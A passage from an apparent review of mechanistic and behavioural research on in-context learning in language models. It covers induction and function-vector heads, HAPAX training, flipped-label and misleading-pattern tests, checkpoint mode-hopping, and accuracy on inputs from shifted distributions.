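Olsson and colleagues based their case for induction heads on the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500. Yin and Steinhardt call this drop the token-loss difference and measured it in the same ablations. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the pattern reversed, and removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models.

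The measure favours copying because ordinary text repeats itself. At token 500, there are about ten times as many earlier passages to match as at token 50, so a copying head lowers the later loss much more than the earlier one. A head that helps the model identify the type of text may help at both positions, in which case the subtraction cancels most of its contribution. In the growth and looping experiments, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions after the first few tokens more than removing induction heads did, which fits this explanation.

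Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference can even move in opposite directions during training, as the next experiment showed.

### Heads that start out as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

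They suggest two explanations. In the first, which they favour, induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and models replace it once they have learned something better. In the second, the heads keep doing induction but take on other functions too, so their attention on random tokens follows the induction pattern less closely. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores is very damaging, which counts against the second explanation, because such heads should matter less if induction were an essential part of what they do. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

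Few-shot accuracy began to rise along with the induction heads, well before function-vector heads appeared. This order is consistent with a model having to learn to copy before it can learn to infer a task, but it doesn't prove it, just as the coincidence in timing didn't prove causation in 2022. The direct test is to train a model under conditions where copying helps little.

### Training without credit for copying

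Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a method they call HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its training ignores every token that an induction head could have predicted. If the pair of tokens $(x_{j-1}, x_j)$ has already occurred in the text, position $j$ doesn't count. The loss is

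$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $U$ contains only the remaining positions. In a text about the Dursleys, the model gets no credit for predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" the second time. It still gets credit for "Dursley" after a word that hadn't preceded it before.

Two models with a billion parameters were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left 31.7% of the tokens out of the training loss. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

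Training on fewer tokens would also weaken a model, so they trained a third one that skipped the same number of positions, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this third model continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The loss of copying therefore comes from which tokens the training ignored rather than how many. If the ordinary model stayed near 94%, HAPAX must have ended at around 30%, so some copying came back even though training never directly rewarded it.

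Their earlier attempts also failed because of this persistence. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy from a neighbouring position instead. A smaller model formed three times as many induction heads after they reset the existing ones to random weights during training.

Şahin and colleagues ran their main test on 34 tasks they class as abstractive, with five demonstrations each. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, though, so the correct one often appears in a demonstration. They therefore ran every task again with demonstrations that never contained the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

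| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

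HAPAX, the model that could barely copy, did about as well overall as the ordinary model, and clearly better when the answer wasn't in the prompt. On country-to-capital prompts it scored 42.3%, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model. When the answer was kept out, both models began to improve at about the same point in training, so weak copying did not delay the more abstract ability. HAPAX still developed function-vector heads, and these again mattered more than the heads with high prefix-matching scores. Function-vector heads can therefore form without an early phase of strong induction, even if many go through one in normal training.

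HAPAX's lead of 22.1% to 15.1% over the ordinary model probably overstates its advantage, because keeping the correct answer out of the demonstrations makes copying harmful as well as removing its benefit. The most extreme case is the sentiment task, which has only two labels, positive and negative. All five demonstrations therefore carry the wrong label, and a model that follows them will fail. On this task the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while HAPAX rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. A person who trusted the demonstrations would presumably do as badly as the ordinary model.

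Tasks on word forms, translation and capitals make a fairer comparison, because the answer seldom appears in the demonstrations and keeping it out barely changes the results. HAPAX did better on all of these tasks.

The absolute scores are low. Neither model got more than 2.5% of antonyms or of translations from Japanese right, so they had hardly any ability to preserve on such tasks. Both models are small and were trained on little text by current standards. The main result also comes from a single random seed, though two further runs with other seeds, hardware and numerical precision showed similar patterns. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, in which HAPAX scored 25.2% against the other model's 23.0%, and 30.3% against 18.4% when the answer was kept out of the prompt.

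Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that ignored both exact repeats and tokens resembling an earlier pair, which together made up 52.5% of the text. Copying fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the standard prompts fell to 10.9%. The lower accuracy could be due to the lack of loose copying or to learning on less than half the text, and it is hard to tell which. The model still named 29.1% of capitals, almost the same as the ordinary model.

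Results from HAPAX also support the criticism of the token-loss difference. In the ordinary model, the measure again jumped early in training, but in HAPAX it got worse as training went on, even though few-shot accuracy was rising. Şahin and colleagues then restricted the measure to samples where copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. The jump disappeared in the ordinary model, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues observed thus seems to mark when a model learns to copy, and is little evidence of when it learns to infer a task from examples.

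### The tasks that needed copying

The three sentence-level tasks are the clear exception. In these, the model has to identify the topic of a news item, identify the sentiment of a sentence or answer a multiple-choice question. On the standard prompts, HAPAX scored 9.4% against the comparison model's 39.2%. Without these tasks, HAPAX would have been slightly ahead overall, at roughly 20% to 19%.

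Classification tasks may be the exception because, although they are classed as abstractive, a model can answer them by copying. The possible labels are few and usually appear in the prompt, so the model can find a similar sentence and reuse its label. HAPAX may have lost this ability because its training ignores repeated pairs, such as a colon followed by "positive", which recur throughout a list of labelled examples. Şahin and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the results on openly extractive tasks. When the task was to pick the first of five words, HAPAX's accuracy was 17.1%, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model.

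Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, found a similar dependence in a fully trained model, Llama-3.1-8B. In their prompts, they labelled letter sequences with a pattern, such as "X H X H", as "Foo" and random ones as "Bar". Two other tasks used patterns of word meaning, such as a fruit followed by an animal. When they removed the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, the share of patterned inputs that the model labelled correctly fell by 75–77 percentage points for letters and 53–63 for words.

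Part of this drop is a shift towards the other label, since accuracy on the random inputs rose by 3–38 points. There were equally many inputs of each kind, so overall accuracy fell by about 19–31 points. That is still a large loss, and larger than Yin and Steinhardt's results would suggest. Doan and colleagues did not spare function-vector heads, which may explain some of the difference. The task probably also contributes, because a model can only learn what "Foo" means from the prompt.

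### Adding more copying

If limited copying ability held back few-shot learning, training models to copy more should help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens into the training text. Snippets preceded half of the texts at first, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed forward and reversed repeats. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and gave every version the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

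On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. At a billion parameters, the best version with snippets averaged 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for natural text alone. On 19 small tasks from the function-vector literature, the two smaller models did about as well either way, but the largest did clearly better with natural text alone. Natural text alone also gave the lowest loss on new documents at every size.

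Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't make a model rely on it. Results from the smaller models support this, since their induction heads emerged in earlier layers but few-shot accuracy didn't improve. The evidence from the largest model is weaker because the snippets didn't strengthen induction. The model trained on natural text had higher early peaks and more heads with a positive induction score. At that size, the better model could equally have been the one with more induction.

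Their ablations support the same conclusion. Removing the top induction heads from the largest natural-text model cut its score on the small tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads cut it by 4.0%. The experiment did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, and some of the tasks ask the model to choose a word from a list, so the apparent contradiction with Yin and Steinhardt may not be real.

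Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, took the opposite approach and built copying into the architecture. They note that about 60% of tokens in a popular training dataset have already appeared in the preceding text. Their models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, have an extra component at the output that points to earlier positions and proposes the tokens there. The probability of the next token $v$ is a mixture,

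$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau)$$

where $p_{\text{vocab}}$ is the usual prediction, $\alpha(\tau)$ is the weight on position $\tau$, and the model sets $\lambda$ afresh for each token.

The rest of the network then needs fewer induction heads. On a short repeated sequence, the largest models had four and copied better than ordinary models, which had 13 to 15. Average accuracy on standard questions without demonstrations rose by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. The largest of these gains was on a test whose answer often appears earlier in the passage. Scores on few-shot tasks in long prompts rose much more, from 20.7 to 28.3 with full attention and from 16.6 to 30.3 in a model whose ordinary attention reaches back only 256 tokens.

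The improvement in few-shot learning may not come from better copying, because the models also got better at predicting tokens that they did not copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to training, because the extra component gives the rest of the network a clearer error signal. When they blocked that signal but kept the component, most of the improvement disappeared. They also didn't separate few-shot tasks by whether the answer was in the prompt, so the gains could well come from looking things up in long texts. The models are better evidence that another component can take over a network's copying than that a network can do without copying.

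### Whether class matching is a form of induction

A defender of Olsson and colleagues could reply that most of these experiments test too narrow a version of the 2022 proposal, which also covered matching by similarity. The components in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* that look up labels by the class of the input have the same form as an induction circuit. If that counts as induction, selecting induction heads by how they attend to random tokens could miss many of them.

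This reply is largely right for prompts with labels. The function-vector score, too, can miss heads that find the right label in the prompt. These heads are useful because they return one label for some inputs and another for the rest, but the score tests a head's average output over many prompts, which blurs that difference. Such heads could therefore score low on both measures, so the results of Yin and Steinhardt don't show that they are unimportant.

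The reply doesn't explain how a model can name Kenya's capital when the name isn't in the prompt. A head that matches countries would have to pass on something more general than "Paris" or "Tokyo", such as "the capital of this country", and the weights would have to supply the name. Some heads do seem to pass on something more general. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, so that 1 + 1 makes 3. It describes heads arranged like an induction circuit that carry the operation "add one" to the new sum, whereas an induction head would carry a token. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a weighted combination of the demonstrations, which would make its construction fairly similar to a lookup.

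One could call all of this induction, but that would change the claim's meaning. In 2022, induction heads were appealing because they explained where an answer comes from. In this explanation, the model finds an earlier case and reuses its outcome. If the heads can carry a task instead of an outcome, the answer no longer comes from the prompt, and the explanation is hard to distinguish from the function-vector account.

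The evidence therefore suggests that literal copying does not produce most few-shot answers in models above a billion parameters, at least on the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used, and copying cannot produce abstractive answers at all. The evidence also counts against the claim that models need a phase of strong copying before they can learn abstractive tasks, although HAPAX kept enough prefix matching that a weaker dependence remains possible. It remains consistent with the claim that models answer label prompts by finding similar demonstrations and reusing their labels, and the sentence-level results give that claim some further support.

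## When the demonstrations show a misleading pattern

To find out whether a model follows a surface regularity or the real task, researchers build prompts in which the two lead to different answers. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, illustrate the idea with simple sums:

```
8 − 7 → 1
1 + 1 → 2
192 − 189 → 3
68 − 60 →
```

The answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, a pattern that has nothing to do with the questions. A model that continues the sequence gives 4, while one that does the subtraction gives 8. An induction head would produce neither, since neither number follows an earlier arrow.

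In the actual test, Wen and colleagues used 32 demonstrations, so the sequence leads to 33. They also built tests around other misleading regularities.

| Test | Regularity in the demonstrations | Test input | Counted as wrong | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | The answers run from 1 to 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Repeated answers | Every answer is 83 | Find a if −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
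| Flipped labels | Praise has the label "Negative", criticism "Positive" | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Surprising truths | True claims sound true, false ones sound false | Silver conducts electricity better than copper | False | True |

The repeated-answer test comes closest to literal copying, because an induction head could copy the answer, 83, from any earlier line. In other versions, the model has to count how often a letter occurs in a word, predict what a piece of code prints, or judge whether a conclusion follows logically, and the demonstrations again all have the same answer.

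A model passes the flipped-label test by following the prompt even where it contradicts what the model learned in training, but it passes the repeated-answer and successive-answer tests by doing ordinary arithmetic despite a regularity in the prompt. A model that gave more weight to its prompt would probably do better on flipped labels and worse on the other two, so the tests don't all measure the same ability.

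Wen and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to a "parrot" and the right ones to "intelligence". The "parrot" label is a little unfair, because "each answer is one more than the last" fits all 32 demonstrations as well as arithmetic does, just as several rules fitted the daxes and feps. A person might also take 33 to be the expected answer, at least if they thought they were solving a puzzle. The test shows which pattern a model follows when the demonstrations fit both.

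### A score that collapses and recovers

Wen and colleagues ran the tests on OLMo3, an open model with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its developers released the training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from general pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. These are base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

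For each test input, they compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, such as 6 and 33, and counted the item as correct if the true answer was more probable. They averaged the results over four random draws of demonstrations. This way, a model can't lose points for an oddly phrased answer. But an item can count as correct even if some third number was more probable than both 6 and 33.

OLMo3-32B gave the true answer more often than OLMo3-7B on the same prompts, but its accuracy could drop suddenly. On the successive-answer test with sums, it scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval added less than 1% to the text it had been trained on. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% on letter counting, one of the repeated-answer tests, throughout pre-training.

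Flipped labels produced similar swings. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the small models consistently gave the usual label, while the large ones often followed the demonstrations. Wen and colleagues call these swings mode-hopping and also found them in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, another open model.

Accuracy may swing between checkpoints even without a misleading pattern. In another test, the prompt gave about 90 unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could name one such figure about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as who the person's doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. That test had only five questions per figure, so it is weaker evidence than the sums, which had 494 test inputs.

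### Noise, metrics and optimisation

A fall from 81% to 0% and back looks like a measurement error, so Wen and colleagues checked several mundane explanations. One was that the checkpoints were erratic, in which case ordinary few-shot scores should fluctuate too. But accuracy on ten common datasets with undistorted demonstrations was stable across training.

Another possibility is that the scoring method exaggerates small changes. If a model gives 6 a probability of 0.30 and 33 a probability of 0.29, a shift of 0.01 in each can reverse the result. The sums may be especially prone to this because the sequence always leads to 33, so a slightly stronger expectation of 33 could change the results for many items at once. Wen and colleagues also plotted the difference between the two probabilities, which would barely move if the changes were small, and found the same swings.

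They also tested whether the swings were a side effect of weight updates overshooting during training. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint for one more update, the answer probabilities hardly changed, even with a very large step size. This rules out jitter between single updates, but it is weaker evidence against slower drift over the many updates between neighbouring checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints, which should cancel out some of that drift, reduced the swings but did not remove them.

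Larger models had no advantage on these tests when Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training computation instead of equal amounts of text. A 32-billion-parameter model needs far more computation per token than a 7-billion-parameter one, so the same amount of computation trains it on less text.

### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues explain the swings as competition for limited capacity in the network. In their account, a model learns shallow circuits early in training, and more general circuits must later compete with them. The text in each stretch of training determines which circuits prevail. They mention induction heads as a possible source of the pattern answers and function-vector heads as a possible source of the task answers. But they measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether any head weakened at 2.19 trillion tokens.

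Their best evidence for part of this account comes from an experiment that continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of its original training data. Randomly chosen text again produced large swings on the successive-answer sums. Text that had favoured the pattern answer in the original run kept the model giving that answer, and text that had favoured arithmetic kept it doing arithmetic. So recent training data influences which answer the model gives, at least for this model and this test. Competition between circuits would explain that, but so would a general shift in how strongly the model predicts that sequences will continue.

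The data also don't support the idea of a single switch for the whole model, which the word "mode" suggests. A checkpoint that followed flipped labels on one dataset often failed to do so on another. Across checkpoints, the correlation between two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, was only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic tasks was near zero. The correlation between reworded versions of the same dataset was strong, which suggests that the swings are real but specific to particular cues. Correlations were higher in the larger models.

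The results may also matter for later training. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well across their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After identical further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. But with so few checkpoints, it is hard to know how well the tests predict such differences in general.

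### When random labels did little harm

The flipped-label test grew out of an older dispute about whether the labels in demonstrations matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. They used each model in two ways, predicting the label from the input or choosing the label that made the input most probable, and so counted 12 models. Random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

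GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions even when every demonstrated answer was wrong. This is hard to explain by copying or rule inference. Suppose a task has two classes and half of the demonstrations have the wrong label. A model that copies a recent label, or the label of a similar input, should be right about half the time. Inferring a rule should do no better, because randomly labelled examples contain no rule to find. If every label is wrong, copying and rule inference should both do worse than guessing.

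The result fits task selection much better. A film review followed by "positive" still shows that the task is sentiment classification, even if the reviewer hated the film. The model can then apply the link between reviews and labels that it learned in training. Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account predicts a similar result.

Min and colleagues then changed other features of the demonstrations to find out which ones the models used. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3–16 points in most set-ups. When the models predicted labels directly, performance was 5–16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the right set. Giving only inputs or only labels worked about as well as giving no demonstrations, or worse. Performance therefore depended on the demonstrations showing the kind of text, the possible labels and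 the paired format, but hardly on whether the pairs were correct.

They took this to suggest that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, at least in the strict sense of learning the link between inputs and labels. They also reported exceptions. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset.

### Why the effect looked so small

The exceptions turned out to be common. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets. On average, each additional percentage point of correct labels raised accuracy by about 0.31 points, which implies a gain of about 31 points from entirely wrong to entirely correct labels. The slope was 0.815 for hate speech but slightly negative for some datasets. Correct labels tended to matter least on tasks the model could hardly do even with them, so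 averaging over all tasks hides much of the effect.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as accuracy. With random labels, LLaMA-2-70B's average log-probability for the correct label on SST-2 fell by 0.51, so the probability was typically about 1.7 times lower. Random labels significantly hurt performance in almost every case where the model could do the task with correct labels. Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little harm: they did not measure probabilities, they used only 16 demonstrations, only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and some of their tasks may have been too hard for the models.

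Pan and colleagues found the same dependence on model size and number of demonstrations. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew, although even models with 350 million parameters did better than guessing. With numbers as labels, which give no hint about the task, accuracy rose steeply with model size. Given 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with numbers paired consistently with inputs than with familiar labels paired at random. Task selection therefore seems to explain most of the small models' performance in these experiments, while larger models also used the pairs.

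In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied these two measures to checkpoints of several open models. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with symbols as labels often moved in opposite directions, in some models more than half the time. They interpret this as competition between two abilities, but two scores that fluctuate independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Their finding that these conflicts became less intense in larger Pythia models is more informative, but it doesn't settle whether the abilities compete.

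### Models that follow flipped labels

Flipped labels give a model an alternative rule to follow, unlike random labels, which it can do little with except ignore. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score close to 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below the level of guessing. Small models changed much less, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing.

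Like the result with exchanged colour labels, this result counts against pure task selection but not against looking up the label of a similar example. Together with the earlier random-label results, it suggests that larger models rely relatively more on the prompt. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 demonstrations on newer models and again found that flipped labels influenced larger models more.

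The point at which the shift happens is much less clear. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels from a few demonstrations. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% without demonstrations, 92.5% after eight correct ones and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. The final score is close to chance, so the model had stopped reliably giving the usual label but had not adopted the new one. One would expect this if the lookup and the meaning of the label words had about equal influence, as Gao and Gao measured in Qwen3-4B.

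But accuracy was still falling as Krishna Kumar added demonstrations. It dropped by only 5–10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, so a longer prompt might have taken it below 50%. Kossen and colleagues filled the whole context window and found that models with 7 billion or more parameters could predict flipped labels better than chance. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. So some small models can learn flipped labels, though they seem to need more help from the prompt.

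Even large models treated the flipped labels differently from normal ones. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, confidence levelled off lower than it did with normal labels, and telling the models about the reversal in the prompt helped only at first. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped ones but harder than normal ones. Prior knowledge apparently still works against the demonstrations, even after the model's most probable answer has changed. On a yes-or-no reasoning task with reversed answers, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone did far worse than adjusting the weights.

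Further training also affects how models respond to misleading labels. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models learned nonsense labels better, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters, but none scored clearly below chance on flipped labels, while ordinary PaLM scored as low as 31%. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and did follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the tuned models' ability to follow flipped labels. That training included no flipped labels, so the models had learned something more general about taking labels from the prompt.

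### Which answer wins

The same model can evidently follow the misleading pattern or give the right answer. OLMo3-32B did the sums at one checkpoint and continued the sequence at the next, and LLaMA3-70B went from copying a false label to naming the right concept as the prompt included more correct examples. Size, task and training checkpoint all affect which behaviour appears, so a single conflict test isn't enough to classify a model as a copier or a rule learner.

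The correct answer and the one suggested by the demonstrations may both be available while the model processes a single prompt. *In-Context Fixation* tested base models on eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Qwen3-8B ranked "dog" above "cat" 86% of the time when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight were "cat", and never when all eight were. Random labels hurt performance less than one repeated label, presumably because they kept both options in the prompt.

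The study converted the vectors from intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B directly into word probabilities to see how the answer developed. In layers 9 to 11 of 16, "dog" was more probable than "cat" on nearly every item, even when all the labels were "cat". The later layers reversed this. The paper concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. However, the score counted only descriptions of dogs, so middle layers that always favoured the word "dog" would give the same result. The same measurements on descriptions of cats would show which explanation is right.

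Activation patching gives firmer evidence about the override. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a balanced prompt restored 98.4% of the lost probability of "dog". Much of the repeated label's effect therefore comes through attention in a few layers, and the rest of the model can still produce the right answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that when the prompt states a rule outright, information can also be present without determining the answer.

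A small change to the prompt can reverse the result. In the cat-and-dog task, one correctly labelled dog placed just before the test input raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. Kossen and colleagues found a milder effect of order when they switched between normal and flipped labels halfway through a prompt. After equal numbers of each, the models' predictions favoured the more recent labelling.

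## Accuracy on inputs unlike the demonstrations

A model can also fail when its demonstrations are correct and contain no misleading pattern, because the test input is a different kind of text. LLaMA-7B's part-of-speech tagging got much worse on sentences outside its prompt, but the experiment didn't measure how far those sentences were from the demonstrations. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) generated test inputs at set distances to see whether accuracy falls as the distance grows.

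### A definition of learning that includes new distributions

Let $c$ be the correct rule for a task with two labels, and let $f$ be the model together with its prompt. On a set of inputs $D$, drawn from a distribution $P$, the model's error is the share of wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{error}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq c(x)] \le \epsilon$$

The model has learned the rule if the error also stays below $\epsilon$ on a test set $E$ from any other distribution $Q$ over the same kind of input, with high probability:

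$$\Pr[\mathrm{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, the model must get at least 90% of the answers right on at least 95% of such test sets. The definition doesn't specify how a learner works, so it can apply to a model whose weights never change. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, and treats how well it works as a question for experiments.

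The definition adapts PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. De Wynter describes the adaptation as a change of notation, but it seems to demand much more than the standard framework, in which test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Without that condition, no learner can offer a general guarantee. If every demonstration began with a 0 and every test input with a 1, two rules could agree on all the demonstrations and disagree on every test input. Failing the definition for some $Q$ therefore doesn't distinguish in-context learning from other methods. How quickly accuracy falls as $Q$ moves away from $P$ is more informative.

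### Parity strings at a measured distance

In the parity task, the model receives a string of zeros and ones and must output 1 if the number of zeros is even and 0 if it is odd. A random machine with one state for each digit generates the strings. At each step it either stays in its state or switches to the other, and in one of the states it can also end the string, with a fixed probability of 1/10. A machine that rarely switches produces long runs such as 00001111, while one that switches often produces strings more like 01011010, but the parity rule is the same for both.

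The distance between two distributions is

$$\delta = \lVert P - Q \rVert_\infty$$

which is the largest difference between corresponding probabilities. This presumably refers to the probabilities inside the machines, since no single string is likely enough to produce a difference of 0.85. If one machine switched with a probability of 0.05 and the other with 0.90, the distance would be 0.85. De Wynter built five test sets for each task, at distances of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 from the source of the demonstrations.

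Parity best separates the effect of distance from that of length, because its strings average 17 or 18 digits at every distance. In most of the other tasks, inputs also get longer as the distance grows. The average string grows from 40 characters to 179 in the substring task, and from 86 to 567 in the reversal task. Accuracy on these tasks could therefore fall because of length alone.

### Nine tasks and four models

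De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with 0 to 100 demonstrations, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. Some prompts contained only demonstrations. Others added a description of the task, the data generator's code, an automatically improved instruction, or worked steps (chain of thought). In the data, 5% of the items had deliberately wrong labels to guard against memorised answers, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%.

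The table shows the highest average across the models for each task, in per cent. Guessing would get about half the answers right on every task except the last.

| Task | Best average | Demonstrations | Best with nonsense instructions | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94 | 50 | 92 | 87 |
| Check a path that visits every point of a graph once | 89 | 100 | 68 | – |
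| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81 | 10 | 78 | 84 |
| Parity | 80 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Check moves that join two parts of a maze path | 77 | 100 | 74 | – |
| Check the result of stack operations | 73 | 50 | 56 | 72 |
| Check a full path through a maze | 63 | 50 | 54 | – |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61 | 100 | 51 | 72 |
| Compute a vending machine's final balance | 16 | 5 | 8 | – |

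Seven of the nine averages peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations, many more than few-shot prompts usually contain. Performance also varied between tasks of similar formal difficulty. A machine with a fixed number of states can solve both the substring task and the full maze task in one pass, but the models' best averages on the two tasks were 31 points apart.

The simple classifiers were decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and a small neural network. De Wynter ran them on five tasks, and they beat the language models' average on three, although the best single language model beat them on every task except parity. The comparison favours the classifiers because they trained on 2,000 examples, while the prompts held at most 100.

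The neural network's 95% accuracy on parity is suspiciously high. Small networks are known to struggle to learn parity from random strings, because changing any one digit changes the answer. The generated strings may therefore have contained some simpler feature that predicted the label. If so, the language models could also have reached 80% without counting zeros.

### When the instructions are nonsense

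For one kind of prompt, de Wynter replaced the task description with sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus". Accuracy was sometimes zero with few demonstrations, but with many it came within three points of the best ordinary prompt on four tasks, including parity. De Wynter counts most of the other tasks as near matches because the gaps are about as large as the variation between models. But the 21-point gap on the graph task is large, and 51% accuracy on the reversal task is no better than guessing. Meaningless instructions seem to lower accuracy only slightly when the demonstrations are enough to show the model what to do, but for some tasks they aren't enough.

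A Bayesian account of task selection predicts that the instruction should matter less as demonstrations accumulate. For two candidate tasks $c$ and $c'$, an instruction $s$ and demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, the odds are

$$\frac{p(c \mid \text{prompt})}{p(c' \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(c)\,p(s \mid c)}{p(c')\,p(s \mid c')} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i, y_i \mid c)}{p(x_i, y_i \mid c')}$$

if the demonstrations are independent. The first factor stays the same however many demonstrations there are, while the product can grow exponentially. If the instruction happened to favour the wrong task by 1,000 to 1, and each demonstration were twice as probable under the right one, ten demonstrations would roughly cancel the instruction. Twenty would favour the right task by about 1,000 to 1. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove a result of this kind for instructions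 that the training data doesn't cover. Their result requires that training does cover the task itself, so it explains how a model could ignore a strange instruction, and not how it could learn a new rule.

Nonsense in the worked steps reduced accuracy much more than nonsense in the description. It lowered average accuracy to about 23%, mostly because the models stopped giving answers in a readable format.

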